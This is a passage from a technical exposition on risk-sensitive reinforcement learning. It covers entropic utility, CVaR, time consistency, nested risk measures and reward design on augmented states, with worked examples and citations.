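The new discount breaks the tie between the three policies in the coin toss. Each payment adds exactly 1 to the return, so we can ignore the original discount. Heads gives a reward of 0.632 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.368. Tails gives 0 and leaves later rewards unchanged. Picking 1 in C gives 0.632.

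| Choice in C | Score after heads | Score after tails | Average | Entropic value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the coin | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 1 |
| At random | 0.748 | 0.316 | 0.532 | 0.760 |
| Same as the coin | 0.865 | 0 | 0.432 | 0.566 |

All three policies still pick 1 in half of their visits to C, but a pick after heads now counts 0.368 times as much as a pick after tails. The policies therefore have different occupancy measures under the new discount, and a reward that is linear in those measures can assign them different values.

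The new reward and discount depend only on β and the original reward, not on the transition probabilities, so they order all policies correctly in every environment with the same states and actions. This meets the strongest of the three requirements for a reward.

When no reward is negative, maximising the entropic value is the same as maximising the chance of reaching a target of unknown size, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/β. An agent that collects a return of G reaches the target with probability 1 − exp(−βG). The factor γ′ is the probability that a reward of r leaves the target unreached. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the amount the agent still needs, if it has not yet reached the target, has the same distribution as the original target, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how much it has collected.

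A fixed discount could express the same preference only if every reward before the end of the run is the same. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that a preference determines its multiplier uniquely, except on transitions after which nothing of value can happen. Here the multiplier is exp(−βr), which changes with the reward. If a robot receives 1 per step until its battery fails, for example, the entropic value of its undiscounted total with β = 0.105 ranks policies exactly as an ordinary expected return with γ = 0.9 does.

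### Negative rewards

The discount exp(−βr) lies between 0 and 1 only if βr is never negative, so a risk-averse agent needs rewards that are never negative. Suppose β = 1 and the agent loses 1 at each of two steps. Then r′ is −1.718 and γ′ is 2.718, and the total is −1.718 + 2.718 × (−1.718) = −6.389, which is 1 − exp(2). The arithmetic still works, but a discount of 2.718 exceeds Bowling and colleagues' limit of 1. The designer therefore needs either their relaxed version of the fifth axiom or Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's positive multiplier.

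If every run has the same number of steps, the designer can avoid large multipliers by adding a constant to each reward before transforming it. This raises every total by the same amount, so the entropic ranking does not change. If runs differ in length, the constant favours the longer ones.

Multipliers above 1 can also make the score infinite. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the run ends after each step with probability ½. The expected return is −2. Each extra step halves the probability of a run of that length but multiplies exp(−βG) by exp(β). When β is at least ln 2 (about 0.693), the expectation is therefore infinite and the entropic value is minus infinity. A policy with this distribution of run lengths then has the same entropic value as any worse policy.

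### What discounting the return does

The transformation treats the return as a plain sum. With discounting, the return is r + γx, where x is the return from the next step onwards, and its utility is

u(r + γx) = r′ + exp(−βr)u(γx)

The last term contains u(γx) instead of u(x). Writing u with its risk aversion as a subscript gives

u_β(γx) = (1 − exp(−βγx))/β = γu_βγ(x)

The utility function for the future therefore has risk aversion βγ instead of β. After k steps, the effective risk aversion is βγᵏ. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it falls to 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.01 after 44.

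Discounting has this effect because the entropic value penalises small gambles proportionally less than large ones. CVaR does not, because halving every outcome also halves it. This is one reason why, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* notes, CVaR is a coherent risk measure and the entropic measure is not.

The change in risk aversion can reverse a preference. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent chooses between a certain 0.58 and an even chance of 0 or 2. If payment is immediate, the gamble is worth 0.566 and the agent prefers the certain amount. If an empty step delays both options, the effective risk aversion falls to 0.9. The gamble is then worth 0.600, measured at the time of payment, and the agent prefers it.

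This violates memorylessness, which every reward with a positive multiplier satisfies. So even a transition-dependent discount cannot, in general, express the entropic value of discounted returns.

*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives a similar example with costs. Someone has to choose between a 30% chance of owing $1,000 in one year and a 10% chance of owing $2,000 in two years. The discount is 0.92 per year and the risk aversion is 0.001 per dollar. Today the larger, less likely debt has the lower entropic cost, about $367 against $373. Just before the first payment date, the only change is that both debts are due sooner, but the same formula now gives about $425 for the larger debt and $415 for the smaller one, so the smaller debt is better.

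The designer can repair the reward by putting the time in the state. A reward r received at step t adds γᵗr to the return, and the return is a plain sum of these amounts. Replacing r with γᵗr in the earlier formulas gives

r′ₜ = (1 − exp(−βγᵗr))/β and γ′ₜ = exp(−βγᵗr)

These express the entropic value of the discounted return exactly. The state must include the current time, but not the total reward collected so far. In the coin toss, the time did not have to be added because the agent reaches each state at a known time.

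### Policies that change with time

Since the effective risk aversion falls as a run continues, the best action in a state may depend on when the agent gets there. Jaquette established in 1976 that the best policy for discounted exponential utility need not be stationary. Chung and Sobel returned to the problem in 1987 after studying the full distribution of the discounted return, as Bäuerle and Rieder describe. Their recursion is Howard and Matheson's with discounting added:

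V_β(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (1/β) ln Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−βγV_βγ(s′)) }

The value on the left has risk aversion β, while the values on the right have βγ. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) restate the recursion and its consequence, that an agent that knows the state and the time can do as well as one that remembers the full history.

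*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example in which an agent enters a lottery every second step. The prize is 7, paid one step after the choice. The agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a risk aversion of 1, the best plan is to receive 1 in each of the first four lotteries and pay 1 in every lottery after that.

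At the start, a 20% chance of paying 1 and winning nothing weighs heavily. By the fifth lottery, the effective risk aversion has fallen to 0.66, and the higher chance of winning is worth paying for. The plan that changes its choice in this way has an entropic value of 22.8, compared with 21.4 for paying every time, which is the best plan that always makes the same choice. A Markov reward with a fixed discount always has at least one stationary optimal policy, so it cannot make the changing plan the only optimal one.

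The changes eventually stop if the environment has finitely many states and actions. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that below some positive level of risk aversion, a single stationary policy is optimal. The effective risk aversion falls below this level after enough steps, and from then on the agent can follow that policy. If the level were 0.1 and β were 1, this would take at most 22 steps with γ = 0.9 and 230 steps with γ = 0.99. The result is not new, but Bäuerle and colleagues wrote their own proof because they could not verify several steps of the original and found that one of its inequalities was wrong as stated. The result does not extend to environments with infinitely many states.

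They also identify the stationary policy that is optimal for small risk aversion, which is the one with the highest expected return. If several policies tie, it is the one among them with the lowest expected squared return, and higher powers of the return settle any remaining ties in the same way. The original Markov reward therefore already makes this policy optimal, though possibly not uniquely, so a mildly risk-averse designer who cares only about the best policy may not need to change the reward. The ordering of the other policies can still be wrong at any positive β, as the coin toss shows.

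### Keeping the risk aversion fixed

Evan Porteus proposed a way to avoid the dependence on time in 1975. His recursion applies the same risk aversion, θ, at every step:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (γ/θ) ln Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−θV(s′)) }

The agent takes the entropic value of the next state's value V, discounts it by γ and adds the current reward. Each application of this recursion shrinks any error in V by at least a factor of γ, so the recursion has exactly one solution, and a stationary policy achieves it.

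*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) shows how cautious this can make an agent. At each step, the agent can stay safe and receive 0, or receive 1 and take a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives a reward of −10 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises expected return takes the risk. With θ = 0.1, Porteus's recursion gives the risky action a value of −47.59, so the agent always stays safe. If the agent instead maximises the entropic value of the discounted return, starting from the same risk aversion, it stays safe for roughly the first 40 steps and then takes the risk at every step. Few designers would want that plan, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed θ.

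But Porteus's criterion is not the entropic value of the return, because it also depends on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent receives 0 or 2 at step 2, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 1. If the coin lands during the first step, the value at the start is 0.486. If it lands during the second step, the value is 0.459. Both cases have the same return distribution, so any law-invariant measure gives them the same value. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a risk measure applied once to the whole return is somewhat easier to interpret than one applied step by step.

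The two criteria can rank stationary policies differently even when the direct criterion has risk aversion θ/γ, which makes both apply θ to chance in the first transition. Thoppe and colleagues' theorem that the criteria agree on every stationary policy in this case is therefore false. Suppose the agent waits one step and then chooses between a certain 0.58 and an even chance of 0 or 2, with θ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Under Porteus's recursion, the gamble is worth 0.566 after the wait, so the certain amount is better. Under the direct criterion, risk aversion has dropped to 0.9 by then, so the gamble is worth 0.600 and is better than the certain amount.

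One half of the proof holds. By Jensen's inequality, Porteus's criterion never gives a policy a higher value than the direct criterion does. Naskar and colleagues, who include three of the earlier paper's four authors, state the corrected position that the two criteria can rank stationary policies differently.

They also report a bound on the difference for problems where rewards are never negative and every stationary policy reaches an end state in at most K steps on average. The bound concerns the expectation of exp(−(θ/γ)G), which lies between 0 and 1 and is better when lower. The lowest value under Porteus's criterion exceeds the lowest value that any stationary policy achieves under the direct criterion by at most K(1 − γ). Together with the sound half of the proof, this means that Porteus's policy is at most K(1 − γ) worse than the best stationary policy on the direct criterion. With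 K = 10, the bound is 0.1 when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.9 it is 1, which is uninformative because two values between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than that.

### Learning from samples

Porteus's recursion needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Ordinary Q-learning does not need them. After each observed transition, it moves its estimate a small step towards r + γ max Q, which is right on average. Porteus's recursion takes the logarithm of an average over next states, and the logarithm of a single sample is a biased estimate of that quantity.

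Thoppe and colleagues propose two algorithms to get around this. One keeps a separate running estimate of the average inside the logarithm and updates it faster than the values themselves. The other learns x = exp(−(θ/γ)Q) instead of Q. In terms of x, the recursion is

x(s,a) = exp(−(θ/γ)r(s,a)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)[minₐ′ x(s′,a′)]^γ

The average is now on the outside, so a single transition gives an unbiased target. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge to the solution of Porteus's recursion. Naskar and colleagues add that the error after n updates is roughly proportional to 1/√n, even when the agent learns from one continuous stream of experience, provided it keeps visiting every state and action.

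Naskar and colleagues tested both algorithms on a slippery grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 30 for falling. With γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning tended to take the short route along the edge. The algorithm that learns x behaved similarly with θ = 0.0001, and both algorithms took routes further from the cliff with θ = 10. Over 10 repetitions, the algorithm that learns x produced more consistent policies.

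The experiment supports the claim that Porteus's criterion produces cautious behaviour, but it does not measure how close the learned policies come to the best one for the discounted return. The K(1 − γ) bound does not apply because the rewards are negative. The proven learning rate is also of little use for this grid, because its constants depend on the range of possible values of x. The proof bounds that range using exp(θR/(γ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest absolute reward. With θ = 10 and R = 30, the exponent is above 3,000.

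## Why the best plan changes as time passes

Discounting can reverse an agent's preferences under the entropic value, because a delay changes the agent's effective risk aversion. Under CVaR, preferences can reverse even without discounting. The plan with the highest CVaR at the start of a run may include a choice that has the lowest CVaR of the available options when the agent has to make it.

### A plan that fails after one coin toss

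A fair coin flip pays the agent 10 or 0. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. There is no discounting, and the agent wants the highest CVaR at 50%.

The return is at least 10 when the coin gives 10 and at most 4 when it gives 0. The worst half of all runs is therefore the half in which the coin gives 0, and only the choice in those runs affects the score.

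| Choice after the coin pays 0 | CVaR at 50% before the toss | CVaR at 50% after the coin has paid 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on 0 or 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Certain 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the toss, the worst 50% of all runs make up the whole bad branch, in which the coin pays 0. CVaR at the 50% level is therefore the average over that branch, so the spread of outcomes within it doesn't matter and the agent prefers the gamble for its mean of 2. After the coin has paid 0, the agent applies the same measure, still at 50%, to the runs that are still possible. CVaR then averages only the worst half of the bad branch, which is the runs in which the gamble pays nothing.

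An agent that recalculates at every step will plan to gamble and then take the certain 1. Measured from the start, this behaviour has a CVaR of 1, half that of the plan. Before the toss, the agent would give up any amount of reward below 1 to commit itself to the gamble. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares this with hyperbolic discounting, the better-known pattern in which people plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it is close. In both cases the agent either abandons its plan or gives up something to enforce it.

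The best plan under the variance-penalised mean also changes in the same example. Suppose the agent takes the certain 1 if the coin pays 10. Gambling after a 0 then gives a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 22.25, while taking the certain 1 gives a mean of 6 and a variance of 25. The gamble has a higher mean, and it also has a lower overall variance because it brings the average total after a 0 closer to the total after a 10. Once the coin has paid 0, the gamble scores 2 − 4λ and the certain payment scores 1, so the agent switches to the certain payment whenever λ is above 0.25.

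*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) gives a financial example. The seller of a stock option hedges it over two periods, using the CVaR of the final loss to choose the hedge and the amount of capital to hold. The initial calculation assumes a second-period hedge that is no longer the best one when the second period begins, which leaves the seller with 6% too little capital.

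### Why expected reward does not have this problem

For an agent that maximises expected Markov reward, the best value V(s) obtainable from state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

The expected return from s is an average of the expected returns from the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. Raising the expected return in one branch by x therefore raises the total by γ times that branch's probability times x, whatever the other branches contain. As a result, the advantage of one choice over another within a branch can change in size but cannot change sign. In the coin example, the gamble's mean is 0.5 higher than the certain payment before the toss and 1 higher after the coin has paid 0.

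CVaR also averages over branches, but the weights depend on the outcomes. With a coin that pays 10 or 0, the branch that pays 0 has all the weight. If both sides of the coin paid 0, the worst half of runs would include failed gambles from both branches, and the best plan would be to take the certain 1 every time. An agent that has just received 0 should therefore gamble if the coin could have paid 10 and take the 1 if it could not. A reward that depends only on what has happened, even on the whole history, is the same in both cases, so gambling cannot have the higher expected reward in one case and the lower in the other.

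*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if, at every stage and after every history, the rest of the policy is still optimal. A related definition applies to risk measures. If two options give the same reward now, and one scores at least as well as the other in every situation that could arise at the next step, a time-consistent measure must also score it at least as well now. CVaR breaks this rule in the coin example. Suppose the agent takes the certain 1 after a 10 under both plans. The plans then tie after a 10, and the safe plan scores better after a 0, but the risky plan scores better before the toss.

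Both definitions require someone to choose a criterion for the later stages. In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, Shapiro and Pichler (2016) trace to Richard Bellman the principle that a plan should not change, and call it rather vague because it leaves this criterion open. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* starts from a policy that no other policy beats uniformly and constructs later risk measures under which that policy remains optimal. In the coin example, using the mean after the coin has paid 0 would make the plan time consistent, but the designer would have to accept an agent that is indifferent to risk after bad luck.

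### Independence and dynamic consistency

The coin example is a violation of independence that unfolds over time. The toss mixes either the certain 1 or the gamble with an equal chance of the good branch, which reverses CVaR's ranking of the two options. Any other violation can produce the same kind of conflict when chance decides whether the agent gets a fixed option C or reaches a choice between A and B.

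The economist Peter Hammond used trees like this in 1988 to argue for independence. He assumed that only consequences matter, so an agent should treat two plans alike if they lead to the same consequences with the same probabilities. He also assumed that an agent partway through a tree should act as it would if the tree began at that point. If such an agent prefers A to B, it will take A if it reaches the choice between them. Choosing at the start between "A if I get there, otherwise C" and "B if I get there, otherwise C" leads to the same consequences as waiting to choose, so the agent must choose the first plan, as independence requires. With a continuity condition added, Hammond's assumptions imply that the agent maximizes expected utility.

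Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent can violate independence and still keep to its plans. He rejected the assumption that an agent should make a later choice as if it had taken no earlier risks. If a person values a gamble as a whole, the outcomes that could have happened but didn't are part of what the person chose, and they may still matter to later choices.

His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either. The coin favours her daughter. Her son then asks for another toss, since she prefers a toss to handing the treat over. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, and would keep tossing forever. She refuses because he has already had a fair chance, and few people would call that irrational.

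On Machina's view, the agent in the coin example should gamble after receiving 0, because it has already had a 50% chance of 10. This is harder to defend than the mother's refusal, because the first toss gave her son a fair chance, which he could reasonably care about, whereas the agent gains nothing now from the 10 it missed. Sticking to the initial plan makes more sense if someone, such as a bank's regulator, holds the agent to a figure calculated at the start.

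Machina's reply does not help a designer who wants to use Markov rewards, because no expected reward can represent preferences that violate independence, even if the agent acts on them consistently.

Keeping to a plan is also easier for a machine than for a person. A designer can compute the policy in advance and deploy a system that never recalculates. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls such policies pre-committed. It also mentions work on the mean and variance of investment returns that treats the problem as a game between the agent and its later selves. The agent then picks the best plan among those it will follow. In the coin example, it takes the certain 1, which is consistent but scores 1 instead of 2 at the start.

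### Nested risk measures

Another way to get consistent plans is to apply the risk measure at every step. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. For rewards r₀ to r_T, a nested risk measure has the form

ρ(r₀, …, r_T) = r₀ + ρ₀(r₁ + ρ₁(r₂ + … + ρ_{T−1}(r_T) … ))

where each ρₜ scores only what the agent is uncertain about at step t. Suppose a measure gives a value of 0 when all rewards are 0, never falls when rewards rise, and lets a reward that is already certain move outside the brackets. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate the theorem that such a measure can be time consistent only if it has this nested form.

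With CVaR at each step, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + CVaR[V(s′)] }

where the CVaR is taken over the next state s′. The best action depends only on the state and the number of steps left. In the coin example, the agent takes the certain 1 on either side of the coin. The values after the toss are 11 and 1, so the value before it is 1. Planning to gamble after a 0 has a nested value of 0, because the agent already scores the gamble at 0 when it works backwards.

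Osogami recommends nested measures to fix the reversals that discounting causes under exponential utility. Porteus's recursion, which keeps risk aversion constant, is also a nested measure.

An objective can have a Bellman equation and still not be expressible as an expected Markov reward. Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two states, and in each the agent can take 1 or 0. Under nested CVaR at 50%, a policy's value is the lower of the two amounts. It is 1 if the agent takes 1 in both states and 0 under each of the other three deterministic policies. A Markov reward can give those three policies the same expected total only if taking 1 instead of 0 adds nothing in either state. But then taking 1 in both states also adds nothing, so all four policies tie. A Markov reward can still make the best policy optimal, but none can order all four policies correctly.

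A nested risk measure also differs from the risk of the total return. Suppose a return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If a single draw decides it, the CVaR at 50% is 0.5. If two successive coin tosses decide it, each adding 0 or 1, the nested CVaR is 0, because the measure averages only the worst half of outcomes at each toss. With ten such tosses, the nested CVaR is still 0, although the chance of a total of 0 is less than one in a thousand and the CVaR of the total is about 3.77.

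Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, show how applying CVaR at every trading date affects a trader who hedges an option. They divide a total error with standard deviation σ into N independent errors, one per date. The resulting loss grows with √N, while the CVaR of the total error settles at a fixed value. With normally distributed errors and a level of 5%, the CVaR of the total is a loss of about 2.1σ, but applying CVaR on each of 252 trading days gives a loss of about 33σ. Cherrat and colleagues therefore apply the risk measure to the total, although this approach is not time-consistent.

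Better design will not avoid this trade-off for most attitudes to risk. In a theorem cited by Cherrat and colleagues, Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that, under mild conditions, the only time-consistent measures that depend solely on the distribution of the total are the entropic measures and their limits, the mean and the worst case. Nested CVaR falls outside the theorem because, like Porteus's criterion, it also depends on when the agent learns each outcome.

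Nested measures are harder to learn from experience than expected reward, because CVaR is not a simple average over next states. Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid this problem by using a different one-step measure, whose simplest version is the expected value of the worst of N independent draws. For an even chance of 0 or 4 and N = 2, the worst draw is 4 only if both draws are 4, which has probability 1/4, so the expected value is 1. An agent with a simulator can estimate this without bias by drawing two next states and keeping the lower value. However, the guarantee on learning speed weakens quickly as the number of steps H grows, because their bound on the total loss during learning contains the factor N^(H−1). For N = 2 and H = 20, this factor is more than 500,000.

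### Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one

A recursion that calculates the risk of a given policy may be useless for finding a better policy. Matthew Sobel showed in 1982 how to calculate the variance of the return by working backwards. If the agent receives r and then a further return G′, squaring r + γG′ gives three terms. Let M₁ be the mean of the return from a state and M₂ the mean of its square. For a fixed policy,

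M₁(s) = r + γE[M₁(s′)]

M₂(s) = r² + 2γrE[M₁(s′)] + γ²E[M₂(s′)]

and the variance is M₂ − M₁². In the coin example, suppose the policy gambles after a 0 and takes the certain 1 after a 10. After a 0, M₁ is 2 and M₂ is 8. After a 10, counting the coin's payment, M₁ is 11 and M₂ is 100 + 20 + 1 = 121. Averaging over the coin gives 6.5 and 64.5, so the variance is 64.5 − 42.25 = 22.25, as before.

To find the best policy this way, the agent would have to choose between the gamble and the certain 1 before combining the branches. The gamble adds variance within its branch but reduces the difference between the branches' means. Its net effect on the total variance depends on the mean of the other branch, which the recursion has not yet used.

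Mark Rowland and colleagues asked in 2019 which statistics an algorithm can calculate recursively. They called a finite set of statistics Bellman closed if, in every environment, its values at one step can be calculated from the reward and its values at the next step. The mean and the mean square together are Bellman closed, but the variance alone is not, because its recursion also uses the mean.

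As Marthe and colleagues report, Rowland and colleagues proved that the only Bellman-closed sets of expected utilities of a discounted return G are essentially its moments, the means of G, G², G³ and so on up to some power. Without discounting, the utilities can also include an exponential factor, which gives the means of G^ℓ exp(λG) for every whole number ℓ from 0 up to some limit.

CVaR at 50% is not Bellman closed on its own, because the CVaR of a mixture can't always be computed from the CVaRs of its parts. A certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 4 both have a CVaR of 0, but when each is mixed equally with a certain 10, their CVaRs become 0 and 2. Marthe and colleagues note that nobody knows of a finite Bellman closed set that includes CVaR.

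An algorithm can still approximate CVaR by tracking many quantiles of the return. Marthe and colleagues prove that with N quantiles and H steps, the error in CVaR at level α is at most H²Δ/(2Nα), where Δ is the range of the reward at each step. They tested this with 1,000 quantiles on a chain of 70 steps, each with an equal chance of a reward of 0 or 1. The error grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, consistent with the bound, but they had to rescale the bound by a factor of 5 to compare the two. For α = 0.1 and all 70 steps, the bound is 24.5, which is loose for a return between 0 and 70.

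There is also an exact formula for the CVaR of a given policy. When the agent learns which branch it is in, the overall CVaR is a weighted average of the branches' CVaRs, each at its own level:

CVaR_α[G] = min Σₛ ζₛ CVaR_{αζₛ/pₛ}[G | s]

Here pₛ is the probability of branch s, and the minimum is over weights ζₛ that add up to 1, each at most pₛ/α. In the coin example, the bad branch gets a weight of 1 and a level of 100%, so the initial plan is risk-neutral in that branch.

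In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues used this formula to search for the best policy by choosing the best action separately at every level. Several later algorithms did the same. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can fail no matter how finely it divides the levels.

To see why, suppose the coin in the example instead pays 0, followed by the same choice as before, or pays 1.5 and ends the run. At the 50% level, always taking the certain 1 gives a CVaR of 1, gambling gives 0.75, and no random mixture of the two does better than 1. After the coin pays 0, the certain 1 has the higher CVaR at levels below two thirds, and the gamble has the higher CVaR above that. The method uses whichever is better at each level and then minimises over the weights, which gives 1.17. No policy achieves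 this value, because an agent has to choose its action without knowing which weights will give the minimum. The two actions tie at the minimum, so the method may even return the gamble.

### What backward planning can optimise exactly

Tracking more information does not solve the problem of finding the best policy. Marthe and colleagues prove this with an idealised algorithm that works backwards through an environment with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. At every state, the algorithm has the full distribution of the remaining return for each action, and it keeps only the action whose distribution has the best score. They call a score Bellman optimisable if this procedure finds the best policy in every environment.

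In the coin example, after the coin yields 0, the algorithm compares a certain reward of 1 with an even chance of 0 or 4, using the exact distributions. CVaR at 50% is 1 for the certain reward and 0 for the gamble, so the algorithm discards the gamble, even though the plan that is best from the start requires it.

A Bellman-optimisable score must satisfy independence and the translation property. The translation property means that adding the same constant to every outcome of two distributions does not change how the score ranks them.

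The score needs independence because the algorithm chooses an action in one branch before it evaluates the others, and translation because it chooses before it accounts for the rewards collected earlier. For each property, Marthe and colleagues build a two-step environment in which a score without that property leads the algorithm to the wrong policy. Of the two properties, CVaR lacks only independence. The expected logarithm of the return lacks only translation, which is why the agent with logarithmic utility gambled only after it had collected more than 1.

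Their Theorem 2 states that the only continuous Bellman-optimisable scores are the mean, exponential utilities, and increasing functions of these. Exponential utilities can be risk-averse or risk-seeking.

The proof begins with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A continuous score that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the expected value of some function f. Now let φ(h) be the certain amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or h. By translation, adding any x to all the outcomes preserves the tie:

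½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating once with respect to h and setting x and h to 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating twice and setting h to 0 gives

¼f″(x) = φ″(0)f′(x)

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every x. Economists use this ratio, with a minus sign, to measure risk aversion. If the ratio is zero, f is a straight line and the score is the mean. Otherwise, f is an exponential function.

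Continuity here means that a small change in the return distribution, measured by how far probability must be moved to produce it, changes the score only slightly. This rules out scoring a distribution by its worst possible return. Backward planning can maximise that score exactly, but the score may change completely when a very unlikely outcome becomes possible. Continuity also rules out quantiles such as the median, but these violate independence anyway.

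With discounting, each step also multiplies the later return by γ, so the translation property must still hold after outcomes are scaled down. Exponential utilities fail this stronger condition. That leaves the mean as the only continuous score that works, unless the utility function can change at each step, as in Chung and Sobel's recursion.

The theorem covers algorithms that choose actions using only the current state and the distribution of later rewards. Some distributional reinforcement learning systems choose actions by CVaR or a similar measure of the remaining return. Marthe and colleagues acknowledge that these systems sometimes learn faster and even achieve a higher expected return, perhaps because the measure changes how they explore. But a policy that applies CVaR separately at each state does not, in general, maximise the CVaR of the total return, and it need not maximise the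 nested CVaR either. Cherrat and colleagues conclude that such a policy in general optimises no stated objective.

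## What adding the accumulated reward to the state can and cannot repair

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, but the designer chooses what the state includes. The augmented state adds the reward collected so far and, where needed, the elapsed discount to the original state. A Markov reward on this augmented state can express any expected utility of the return. For CVaR and the variance-penalised mean, such a reward can make the best policy optimal, but in general it still cannot rank all policies correctly.

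### Paying for changes in utility

Suppose there is no discounting, and let w and w′ be the total reward before and after each step. The designer can express the expected utility E[f(G)] by replacing each step's reward with f(w′) − f(w). Like the history-dependent rewards built from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, these new rewards add up to the change in utility over the whole run, f(G) − f(0), but they depend only on the running total. Their expected sum therefore orders all policies as E[f(G)] does, and the same rule works in every environment.

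Adding the accumulated reward to the state removes the difficulty for the agent with logarithmic utility that chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. If the agent has already collected 0.5, the certain payment now earns ln(1.5/0.5), or 1.099, and the gamble earns 0.973 on average, so it takes the certain payment. If it has collected 2, the certain payment earns 0.405 and the gamble 0.458, so it gambles, as it should.

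In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) point out that Keramati and Gutkin used the same kind of reward in a 2011 model of hunger. In that model, an animal's reward for eating is how much closer eating brings its internal state to an ideal one. Food therefore rewards a hungry animal and penalises one that is already full.

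With discounting, a reward r at step t adds γᵗr to the total, so the state must also record γᵗ. If the learning algorithm still discounts by γ, the designer has to cancel that discount by dividing by γᵗ:

r′ = [f(w + γᵗr) − f(w)]/γᵗ

If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the size of r′ is at most L times the size of r. A utility that jumps can require very large rewards. For example, if f is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, and γ = 0.9, the reward for crossing the threshold at step 100 must be about 37,600.

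Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the accumulated reward and the elapsed discount into a single number, which they call the stock. After each reward, the agent adds the reward to its stock and divides by γ. Suppose it aims for a return of 5 with γ = 0.5, so its stock starts at −5. A first reward of 1 leaves the agent 4 short, and because later rewards count for half, its stock becomes −8.

Let the stock at time t be the discounted reward so far divided by γᵗ. Adding the stock to the state is enough to express the expected utility f of the total discounted reward as expected Markov reward if some number κ satisfies f(γx) = κf(x) + (1 − κ)f(0) for every x. The reward at each step is then κf(new stock) − f(old stock) + (1 − κ)f(0), and the discount factor is κ. For the utility −x², κ is γ². Exponential utility does not satisfy the condition, because discounting changes its risk aversion. Bäuerle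 and Rieder add the discounted total and γᵗ to the state as two separate numbers, which lets them handle any continuous increasing f.

### CVaR as a choice among expected utilities

CVaR is not an expected utility, but Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that it is the highest value in a family of them:

CVaR_α[G] = max over b of { b − E[(b − G)⁺]/α }

Here (b − G)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return G falls below b, or 0 if it does not. Raising b slightly raises the first term by the same amount and the average shortfall by P(G < b) times that amount. The expression therefore increases until P(G < b) reaches α, which makes the best b an α-quantile of the return. The worst fraction α of runs then consists of every run that returns less than b and, if needed, some that return exactly b. The average shortfall of these runs is E[(b − G)⁺]/α, so subtracting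 it from b gives their average return.

For the courier's shortcut, which returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, the best b at the 75% level is 2. The formula gives 2 − (0.5 × 2)/0.75, or about 0.67, which matches the earlier calculation.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this formula in 2011 to find the policy with the highest CVaR. This requires maximising over both policies and b, which can be done in either order. For a fixed b, the agent maximises an expected utility, which is an ordinary problem on the augmented state. They solve that problem for each b and then choose the b with the highest result.

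In the coin-and-gamble example, a coin flip gives a reward of 10 or 0, and the agent then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4. At the 50% level with b = 5, the augmented reward is 2 per unit collected until the total reaches 5, and zero after that. If the coin flip gives 0, the certain 1 yields an augmented reward of 2, while the gamble yields 8 half the time, or 4 on average, so the agent gambles.

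The table gives b − E[(b − G)⁺]/α for the two plans, assuming the agent takes the certain 1 if the coin pays 10.

| b | Gamble after the coin pays 0 | Certain 1 after the coin pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |

A plan's CVaR is its highest score over all values of b, which is 2 for gambling and 1 for safety. Both plans reach their highest scores at every b from 4 to 11.

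The agent also keeps to the plan after the coin pays 0, because b is still 5 and the gamble still earns more than the certain payment of 1. An agent that recalculates CVaR at that point in effect lowers b to 1, which makes the certain payment better.

A search for b that tries only small changes can get stuck between 1 and 2. For any b in that range, the best plan is to take the certain reward of 1, which scores 1. The best score starts to rise only when b passes 2.

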